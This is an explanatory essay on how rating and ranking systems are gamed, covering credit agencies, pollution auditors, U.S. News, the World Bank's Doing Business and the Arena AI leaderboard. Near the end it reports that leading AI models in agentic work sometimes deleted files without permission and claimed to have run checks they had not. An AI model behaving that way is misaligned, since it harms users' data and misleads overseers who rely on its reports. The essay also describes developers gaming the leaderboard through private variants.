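If an issuer's own rater is valuable because it has access to private information, a regulator could give its rivals the same access. The SEC tried this for structured products, such as mortgage securities and CDOs, by amending Rule 17g-5. Since 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate such a product has had to post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can read it. The SEC hoped these other agencies would publish unsolicited ratings and expose inflated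 ones.

Agencies that were not hired to rate a CDO have published very few unsolicited ratings. Rating a CDO takes weeks of skilled work, for which the hired agency earns a large fee and the others get nothing. A harsh unsolicited rating could also annoy a bank that might become a client. The rule gave these agencies access to the information they needed, but no one to pay for the work. Egan-Jones had paying subscribers but lacked that access. The evidence from both cases suggests that an independent check needs both access and funding.

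Bush suggests a cheaper kind of disclosure, in which agencies would have to explain publicly any rating that departs from their own model. The idea draws on an experiment by Jollineau, Tanlu and Winn (2014), who found it effective when combined with investor fees. The agency Griffin and Tang studied often overruled its own model, so it would have had to explain many of its ratings. US law requires agencies to publish their methods and any important changes to them, but not to justify individual departures.

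### The board that would have assigned raters

Senator Al Franken's amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill targeted rating shopping more directly. A board would have chosen the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. Issuers would still have paid, but they couldn't have threatened to hire a different agency.

The Senate passed the amendment in 2010. Section 939F of the final Act required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system of this kind unless it found a better alternative. The SEC reported in 2012 but has never set one up. Bush calls this a failure to carry out what Congress intended.

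In the version Bush describes, a clearing house would handle all contact between issuers and agencies, set the fees and assign the work at random. It would also compare agencies by how often the debt they rated defaulted and by what yields investors demanded on debt with the same rating. Agencies that did badly could face sanctions.

Critics said that the board would be expensive, might favour the three big agencies, and would leave agencies little reason to innovate if they got work regardless of how well they performed. The performance tests are meant to address the last objection, but defaults and yields both have drawbacks as measures. Defaults can take years to appear, especially in a boom. Yields are available at once but only reflect what investors think, so an agency could score well by following the market. Even following the market would have been an improvement in 2007, when it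 was falling faster than the ratings.

Bush thinks that the SEC's existing Office of Credit Ratings could assign the agencies and that the benefits would outweigh the cost. Lucas replies that random assignment would merely spread the work among agencies that are bad at it. No country has tried the scheme on credit ratings at scale, so neither side has results to cite.

### Rotation and second opinions in Europe

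The European Union let issuers keep choosing their rating agency but limited how long they could stay with the same one. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for firms with more incentive to game the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. Investors evidently noticed, because they paid less for those firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

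A 2013 EU regulation limits a credit rating agency's contract with an issuer to four years, after which the issuer must find another agency. But the limit applies only to re-securitisations, securities built from other structured securities, such as CDOs made from BBB mortgage tranches. Agencies with less than 10% of the market are exempt. As Bush points out, hardly anyone had issued a re-securitisation in Europe since 2010, and the EU banned them in 2017, so the rule has had almost nothing to apply to.

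Bush would extend rotation to other structured products. Rotation would shorten the relationships that worried Mählmann, but the issuer would still choose the next agency, and one known for leniency would be attractive. New raters also need time to learn about their clients, which costs money and may make their early ratings worse.

The same regulation requires issuers to get ratings of every structured product from two independent agencies. This helps protect investors against shopping if they always go by the lower rating. Suppose an issuer consults three honest raters and hides the lowest result. The higher published rating is about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, but the lower one is the middle rating of the three, which is right on average. The protection weakens if the issuer consults more agencies. If it consults five and publishes the best two ratings, the lower of those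 is about half a standard deviation too high on average.

Most big structured finance deals already carried two ratings before the EU required them. A second rating doesn't help if both agencies make the same error or loosen their standards, as seems to have happened with collateralized debt obligations.

Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. EU law stops anyone with 5% or more of one agency from holding 5% or more of another, unless the two belong to the same group. An agency also may not rate a company if one shareholder owns 10% or more of both. These limits were a response to evidence, cited by Bush, that Moody's was biased in favour of its two largest shareholders. The exemption for groups is a large loophole, because the three big agencies own more than half of those operating in Europe.

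### Making bad ratings costly

The Dodd-Frank Act also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the government to punish them. One provision exposed agencies to greater liability if issuers quoted their ratings in the official documents for a new security, and within days the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Since SEC rules required those documents to include the ratings, sales of some asset-backed bonds stopped until SEC staff let issuers leave the ratings out.

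Evidence is mixed on whether liability improved ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared company bond ratings before and after the Act. Afterwards, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The change was strongest in industries where Fitch had a small share, which Dimitrov and colleagues take as a sign that Moody's and S&P were protecting their reputations. Huang and Wang found that S&P, but not Egan-Jones, became better at detecting fraud after the crisis, which they attribute to the new liability.

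Both findings can be true. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 firms will fail, and that an agency warns about 15 of them and about 50 sound firms. After a change in the law, it warns about 18 of the failing firms and 150 sound ones. It now misses two failures instead of five, so a regulator looking only at failed firms would see an improvement. But only 11% of its warnings are now correct, down from 23%. Courts mostly hear from people who lost money on a rating that was too high, so fear of lawsuits pushes agencies to give harsher ratings, which are not necessarily more accurate.

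Liability did produce some large payments. S&P paid nearly $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle with the US Justice Department, and Moody's paid a California pension fund $130 million in 2016. Both payments came many years after the ratings, when the analysts and managers had long since collected their bonuses.

Rules about agencies' internal conduct were enforced less strictly. The SEC barred people involved in sales from taking part in ratings, and threatened to suspend or deregister agencies that broke the rule. Its examiners reported in 2015 that senior analysts at some agencies were still discussing fees with clients. According to Bush, the agencies received recommendations for improvement but no suspensions.

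### Random assignment and re-checks in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for changing who chooses the rater comes from audits of factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. For credit ratings, the closest reform they mention is a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general that made issuers pay up front but still let them choose the agency.

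In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and nobody routinely checked the work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take all the required samples, so some auditors must have skipped some of them.

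Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants. They randomly put 233 into a reformed system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
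- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges re-measured pollution at some factories in the old system. Across all pollutants, the ordinary auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They most often reported a reading just under it. The table gives the share of readings for particles in the air that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

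| System | According to auditors | According to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors still reported far too many readings just below the limit, so they were not fully honest. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

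Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories in the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The average also partly reflects a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings were capped.

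The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest factories, so they had the most to fear. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so their experiment doesn't measure how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even if some audits are re-checked. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the sampling may skip it, regardless of who assigns the work.

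Some weaker evidence exists on the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution at factories in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although other things could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Even a 20% re-check rate is a serious risk for an auditor who cheats often, because someone who falsifies ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, has only an 11% chance of avoiding re-checks on all ten.

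The experiment answers part of Lucas's objection, because these auditors could evidently do accurate work once it paid. But measuring smoke is easier than forecasting defaults, and the design depended on that. A second engineer can visit the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A credit rating takes years to test, and even then a single default doesn't prove that the rating was wrong.

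Alignment scores can be only partly checked. A second team can rerun an evaluation on the same model version and catch an evaluator who invented or omitted results. But it has no instrument that measures kindness, and if its judges share the biases of the first team's judges, it will confirm the same mistake.

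## University and country league tables

No instrument measures kindness or the academic quality of a university. Since 1983, the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has asked university leaders to rate one another's universities. Its first college ranking used only these ratings. The current one combines them with figures such as graduation rates, so its scores are partly peer-derived, with people as the judges.

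### University leaders as judges of their competitors

Each year, presidents, provosts and admissions deans rate other institutions from 1 (marginal) to 5 (distinguished), or say they don't know a school well enough to judge it. This survey made up 25% of a school's score in 2007, according to *Criteria Rankings* (Peterson, 2007). UCLA, whose own average rating had just fallen from 4.4 to 4.3, reports that the survey made up 20% in the 2026 edition.

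Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, reports that the survey's response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023. He also describes a long history of college leaders giving dubious ratings or marking other institutions down.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Clemson University in South Carolina. In 2009 Catherine Watt, its former director of institutional research, reportedly told a national conference that Clemson officials rated other schools below average to make their own look better. She later appeared to back away from the remark, and Clemson called the reported statements "outrageous", according to the Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools*. U.S. News ranked Clemson 61st at the time, but its president, James Barker, defended the rating he had given it by arguing that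 its undergraduate experience was the best in the nation. Barker may have been sincere, but such surveys are hard to police because a strategic rating looks the same as an honest one.

One hostile rater can't do much damage in a large survey. If 500 officials rate a university and one of them gives it a 1 instead of a 4, its average falls by 0.006, which wouldn't show in a score with one decimal place. It would take 50 such raters to lower the average by 0.3. EigenBench has much less protection against a hostile rater because its main experiment used only eight judges, so each one controlled an eighth of the trust before any weighting.

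### How published ranks return as peer ratings

University leaders who rate other schools for U.S. News also read its rankings. Bastedo and Bowman (2010), in *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, used a statistical method that estimates several linked causes at once and found that published ranks affected later peer ratings, even after accounting for a school's earlier peer ratings and changes in its quality and performance. The peer ratings therefore partly reflect ranks that U.S. News had already published.

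Robert Morse of U.S. News defended the survey in Inside Higher Ed. He said that reputations are stable because schools change slowly, and that the schools with the highest reputations also have the best graduation, retention and admissions figures. The second point is weaker because ranks also influence those figures. In *Getting on the Front Page*, Bowman and Bastedo (2009) studied admissions at top-tier institutions from 1998 to 2005 and found that moving onto the front page of the rankings substantially improved a school's admissions figures the following year. An undeservedly high rank can therefore attract students who improve the school's figures and make the rank look deserved.

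How long a mistake lasts depends on how much of the score comes from peer ratings. Suppose an error puts a university ten points too high, and raters who go only by the latest edition raise their ratings by half that edition's error. If the survey has 20% of the weight, the score will be one point too high the next year and a tenth of a point too high the year after. If the whole score comes from peer ratings, it will be five points too high and then 2.5. The real effect is probably larger in the U.S. News case, because the rankings also affect admissions.

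EigenBench hides the models' names from the judges, which largely prevents a model's reputation from affecting its ratings. Reputation could affect ratings again if an overseer asked experts to rate well-known AI models by name.

### False figures at Columbia and Temple

Schools also supply many of the figures that make up the rest of the score. In 2021 U.S. News ranked Columbia University second in the country. The Columbia mathematician Thaddeus (2022) then checked the university's data in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* and called some of the figures "inaccurate, dubious or highly misleading". U.S. News asked Columbia to substantiate several of them, including its faculty counts and student–faculty ratio, and dropped the university from the ranking when it didn't (I Love the Upper West Side, *Columbia University Gets Booted From U.S. News Rankings*).

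Columbia eventually admitted to "outdated and incorrect methodologies", according to Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022). In September 2022 U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th without relying on the data the university had submitted. Its teaching had not changed enough to explain the 16-place fall. In a statement quoted in I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*, Thaddeus said it would be ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell, at 17th, but better than Berkeley, at 20th.

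The online MBA at Temple University's business school in Philadelphia ranked first in U.S. News every year from 2015 to 2018. Temple's settlement agreements describe false figures, including inflated undergraduate grades for admitted students, and the Justice Department estimated that the school gained millions of dollars a year in extra tuition (Financial Advisor, *Former Temple University Business School Dean Convicted of Fraud*). In November 2021, a jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of scheming to deceive applicants, students and donors. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*). His criminal case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Supreme Court won't review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple*).

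Prosecutors could act because the students' grades were on record, and Thaddeus could compare Columbia's claims with other information. Nobody has similar evidence to check a university president's rating of a rival as 2 out of 5. Misconduct is therefore hardest to prove in the peer survey, and the same problem would affect an entire alignment score built only from models' judgments.

### Schools that reorganise around the formula

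Most schools that try to raise their rank don't lie, but rankings can still affect how they operate. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) draws on interviews with people at American law schools about how the U.S. News law ranking had changed their work. "Reactivity" is its term for people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The paper describes two ways this happens. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a trivial gap in rank sends better applicants to the higher-ranked school and so becomes a real gap. The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a single number. This makes it harder for staff to defend spending on anything the number leaves out.

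Law schools responded to rankings by moving scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and mailing glossy brochures to the deans who filled in the reputation survey. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, where test scores didn't count towards the ranking at the time. Not all of this was gaming, since schools also commonly expanded their careers offices, which may have helped students find jobs. Espeland and Sauder argue that in either case the schools set their priorities according to the ranking formula.

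Clemson's class sizes show how easily a school can respond to a ranking. The ranking counted the share of classes with fewer than 20 students and the share with more than 50. Watt reportedly said that Clemson capped many classes at 18 or 19 and let those already over the limit grow, according to the Salisbury Post's *Clemson official*. The share of classes with fewer than 20 students rose from 22% in the 2004 edition to 48% about five years later. If a school has one class of 20 and another of 35, moving one student from the first to the second leaves the average class size unchanged but raises the share of classes with fewer than 20 students from zero to half.

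In November 2022, Yale Law School stopped supplying data to U.S. News, and Harvard and dozens of other law schools followed. Yale complained that the formula discouraged public-interest careers and financial aid based on need. U.S. News went on ranking all the schools, using data that the American Bar Association already published, but it rewrote the formula:

| Part of the law school score | Weight before the withdrawal | Weight in the 2023 ranking |
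|---|---|---|
| Ratings by legal academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Ratings by lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| First-time pass rate in the bar exam | 3% | 18% |

The boycott halved the weight of peer ratings and moved the score towards outcomes that outsiders can check. It also showed that a school whose data are public can't leave a ranking. This is rather encouraging for overseers, since an evaluator that can get its own access to a model can score it without the developer's consent.

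Every change of formula also changes the rank of schools that have stayed the same. In the 2023 college ranking, 17 of the 19 factors were new or had new weights, according to an analysis for the faculty senate of Wake Forest University (2023). U.S. News had also dropped five old factors, including several on which Wake Forest usually did well.

### How China kept its place in Doing Business

Governments also compete for rank. From the early 2000s, the World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. Local lawyers, accountants and other experts answered questions about an imaginary firm that obeyed every rule. By its final edition, the ranking covered about 190 economies. An outside review commissioned by the Bank, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), cites an internal estimate that the Bank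 had used the ranking's indicators to justify or monitor projects worth $15.5 billion in lending.

In 2020 the Bank revealed that staff had altered some of the data, and it hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm's report, is most detailed about China in October 2017, when the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and senior Chinese officials were pressing its leaders about the country's rank.

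The draft put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Its score had improved, but a senior Bank official explained by email that countries near it in the ranking "did much better". The Bank's leadership then looked for ways to raise China's rank. Adding Hong Kong's data would have put China 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their average would have raised China's score, but also the scores of other countries with data from two cities.

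Managers chose three data points that applied only to China and where they could claim a "reasonable question" about the original answer, such as how much credit to give a Chinese law on secured loans. The changes added nearly one point to China's score and returned the country to 78th place.

Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation* reports that Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues found no proof that the Bank's then president, Jim Yong Kim, had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not suggest that Chinese officials had behaved improperly. The officials complained about a rank that mattered to them, as any government might. The Bank's failure was to let people who needed those officials' goodwill reach the people who controlled the data.

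The Bank's leaders were less involved in the manipulation of the 2020 edition. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then a Bank director, told staff to find a way to remove Jordan from first place on a list of the countries that had improved most. They checked Jordan's data, found it correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had staff withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered its score by nearly two points and took it off the list. He maintained that the Azerbaijan decision was right. Some of his changes broke only unwritten rules, so staff who objected had no document to cite. Of the 15 people on the team, nine told the Bank's internal auditors they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight had complied.

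### Paid advice and the end of the ranking

The Bank also sold advice to countries it ranked. Under contracts called Reimbursable Advisory Services, middle- and high-income governments paid it for help with reforms, sometimes with the stated aim of improving their Doing Business scores. Saudi Arabia had several large contracts. After China's disappointing draft result, Bank leaders worked with Chinese officials on a series of similar projects. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that the Bank's advice would bring large gains in the ranking. Later that year he oversaw the changes that produced some of those gains.

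This is close to the issuer-pays model, although the countries were buying coaching rather than the rating. Coaching may create a more awkward conflict of interest, because an adviser that marks down a client risks losing its next fee, as a rating agency does, and also admits that its advice didn't work. Members of the Doing Business team said that colleagues from the advisory side lobbied them on behalf of client countries. Alfaro and colleagues recommended banning paid advice on the index.

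They also heard from Bank staff that governments in several countries had told local experts how to answer. They couldn't establish how common this was, and none of the cases was public. But the ranking often relied on only one or two experts per topic in a country, and some let the Bank publish their names, so a government could have influenced the results by contacting only a few people. They recommended keeping every expert anonymous, choosing experts at random from a qualified pool and using many more of them.

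The panel's most drastic recommendation was to drop the overall index and the country ranks. In 2013, an earlier panel had advised the World Bank to stop using overall ranks, but the Bank kept using them. On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business. Four days later, it released the panel's advice on how to repair the report, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

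### A successor without an overall rank

The replacement, Business Ready, follows much of that advice. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) draws on almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms, and comes with materials that let outsiders reproduce the results. It scores 101 economies from 0 to 100 on ten topics and on three pillars (regulation, public services, and how easily firms can comply and operate in practice). It has no table of overall ranks. The Bank sorts the pillar scores into fifths, although it still lists the economies within each fifth from highest to lowest. The Bank planned a full edition covering 164 economies by the end of 2026.

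The World Bank's *General Methodology* explains that the scores are meant to preserve absolute differences so that they can be compared over time. A country whose regulations improve should see its score rise even if its neighbours improve faster. China's regulations improved in 2017, but its rank did not show it.

Newspapers rebuilt the overall ranking that the Bank had left out. The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings* gives Rwanda an overall score of 67.94, the average of its three pillar scores. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs, reforms power business confidence* puts the Philippines 53rd out of 101 and reports that its government is aiming for the top fifth. Anyone who publishes comparable scores should expect readers to rank them, even if the publisher refuses to. Still, nobody can ask the Bank's officials to improve an overall rank that the Bank doesn't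 publish.

Sorting countries into fifths doesn't solve the problem of cut-offs either. On regulation, Estonia scored 75.58 and came last in the top fifth, which also included Czechia at 80.73. Slovenia scored 75.03 and fell into the next fifth, even though its score was much closer to Estonia's than Czechia's was.

### Why one point can be worth seven places

In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined comparisons of schools and hospitals and argued that ranks are far less certain than the scores behind them. An institution's rank depends on the errors in its own score and in every other institution's. When many scores are close together, a small error can move an institution many places.

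Business Ready's regulation scores make a good example. The economies from 10th to 17th place all lie within one point of one another:

| Place | Economy | Regulation score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Portugal | 77.93 |
| 11 | Moldova | 77.76 |
| 12 | United Kingdom | 77.65 |
| 13 | Singapore | 77.64 |
| 14 | Ireland | 77.13 |
| 15 | Georgia | 76.99 |
| 16 | Bulgaria | 76.98 |
| 17 | Latvia | 76.94 |

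If Portugal's score were wrong by one point, its correct rank could be as high as 5th or as low as 17th. At the bottom, South Sudan scored 36.04 and the next economy, Timor-Leste, scored 42.78, so South Sudan would stay last even if its score were six points too low.

The other scores contain errors too. If each had an independent standard error of one point, and the published figures were exactly right, a repeat of the exercise would still put Latvia above Portugal about one time in four. This sensitivity also made Doing Business easy to manipulate. Managers needed to add less than one point, out of a hundred, to China's score to move the country up seven places.

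Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend publishing an interval around each rank. In their examples, the intervals were often so wide that only institutions near the extremes could be told apart with any confidence. They also insist on adjusting for what an institution starts with, since a school that admits strong pupils will get good exam results even if it teaches badly. This adjustment makes the comparison fairer but not necessarily more precise, because the adjustment is uncertain too.

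A ranking may therefore be precise enough for a buyer of AI models to identify one that does much worse than the rest, but much too imprecise to justify choosing the fourth-ranked model over the seventh. If models' rank intervals overlap, an overseer could treat them as tied and choose between them based on price or further tests.

### What publication can improve

The best evidence that league tables help comes from British schools. Wales stopped publishing tables of school exam results in 2001, while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change in *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability* (2013), and found that Welsh schools became markedly less effective relative to English ones. The best quarter of schools showed no effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because education policy in Wales and England was diverging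 in other ways at the time, but the pattern fits the idea that publication mainly puts pressure on weak schools.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined what happened after New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgery death rates. Surgeons and hospitals appear to have avoided sicker patients to protect their figures, and those patients fared worse.

The evidence on Doing Business is limited. According to Alfaro and colleagues, some governments made useful reforms to raise their scores, while others changed minor technicalities or resisted sound advice because following it would have lowered their scores. Countries with better scores also tended to have better outcomes, such as less corruption or more lending. But of the studies the World Bank cited in support of its indicators, only one examined whether a country's outcomes improved when its score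 did.

Alfaro and colleagues still wanted the Bank to publish the individual indicators. They thought these raised the level of policy debate, but that combining them into a rank lowered it. An experiment with Wisconsin hospitals suggests that publishing results can encourage improvement without a ranking. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared hospitals whose results appeared in a public report with others that received a private report or none. The hospitals in the public report made more efforts to improve, particularly where they had scored badly. The report rated each hospital's patient outcomes as better than expected, as expected or worse, so a hospital could improve its rating without lowering another's.

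## The Arena chatbot leaderboard

Arena ranks AI models using votes by visitors to its website. Its scores are relative but not peer-derived, since people do the judging. Arena sells services to developers whose models it ranks, much as the World Bank sold advice to countries it ranked.

### From a blind vote to a rank

A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible don't count towards the ranking.

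Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as EigenBench does with its judges' verdicts. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked against each other even if voters never compared them directly. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and shows which models are effectively tied, much as Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommended for schools.

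The votes measure which answers visitors like, and those answers aren't always true. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

### From a student project to a $3.1 billion company

A handful of students at the University of California, Berkeley, started the leaderboard in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It belonged to the research collective LMSYS until September 2024, when it moved to its own website, which was meant to give it "more independence" (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the team formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). LMArena admitted that it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any developer.

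The company began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses in September 2025. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026), and later that month it shortened its name to Arena. By June its annualized revenue was $100 million, more than three times the December figure. Constantin notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that customers pay according to use, so this income isn't guaranteed to recur. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

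Arena says that nobody can pay to be listed, removed or rescored. If that is true, it avoids the most direct danger of the issuer-pays model. But developers who pay still get detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to their models, which could help them win more votes.

In October 2026, the company also released an Alignment Index, which ranks 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents did real work for users. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. But Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not, which a buyer could not learn from the ranks alone.

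### The Llama 4 that Meta entered and the one it released

In April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could try seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had submitted a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

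In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta had misread their policy and should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's head-to-head results and added the public version to the site. The customised model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental", so Meta hadn't completely hidden the difference. But a buyer who chose Maverick for its rank would have received the public version instead of the one that was ranked.

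### Testing many variants and publishing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the main study of how developers could game the leaderboard. They combined records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, so they had a commercial interest in the result, which they disclosed. They began investigating after noticing that visitors rarely saw one of Cohere's models.

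The study's best-known finding concerns private testing, in which developers could enter unreleased models under codenames, see the scores, and publish only the one they liked. To count these hidden entries, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They used the anonymous models' answers about their own identity to trace 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs.

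This is rating shopping with a single rater. Singh and colleagues simulated it by drawing variants' scores at random around an average of 1200 and keeping the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These figures are consistent only if the scores varied much more in the ten-variant case.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the variants arbitrarily, so the simulated gain is not evidence about the real site. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Luck alone would produce a gain of roughly that size, since the best of 50 identical variants, each with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, would score about 14 points too high on average.

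Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. A gap that large between identical models would arise by chance about one time in four. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that may discard the lower score benefits from chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and chance is a less likely explanation for that gap.

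The dispute is mostly about two different gains. One comes from luck, and LMArena is right that new votes gradually remove it. The other comes from voters actually preferring some variants to others, and it will persist under new votes because voters' tastes stay the same. LMArena considers this second gain a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a post quoted by The Decoder, its team described helping models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences" as positive.

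That defence works if readers of the leaderboard want to know how popular a model is with Arena's visitors, but it is weaker if a government office takes the rank as a sign of general quality. A developer that enters 27 variants is also comparing the best of them with a typical model from a rival that enters one.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear.

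### Unequal shares of the data

Each battle can also give a developer a real user's request to train on. Singh and colleagues used the share of battles each developer's models played to estimate how much of this data the developer received.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All other developers of closed models | 21.8% |
| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
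| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena said the study undercounted open models, reporting 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about labels, because the table lists open models in two groups that total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The site also showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. LMArena said that it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible way to run a popular website, but it gives the leaders more data, which helps them stay ahead. Developers can also get more data by testing private variants. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

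To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different data mixtures, keeping the total amount of training fixed. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Arena data improved performance little on other tasks, so it seems to have taught the model to please a particular audience.

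LMArena objected that ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes, isn't Arena. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained to do well on it. So the 112% shouldn't be read as a gain on the live leaderboard.

Arena has since published its own evidence that training on its votes can raise a model's live rank. In October 2026 it reported using five million votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, to train image generators. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Arena presents this as a useful training method, and the images may well be better, but it also means that access to the votes is a competitive advantage.

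### Models that disappeared

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had stopped or nearly stopped appearing in battles, without notice to their developers. The official list of retired models included only 47. Of the models dropped without notice, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

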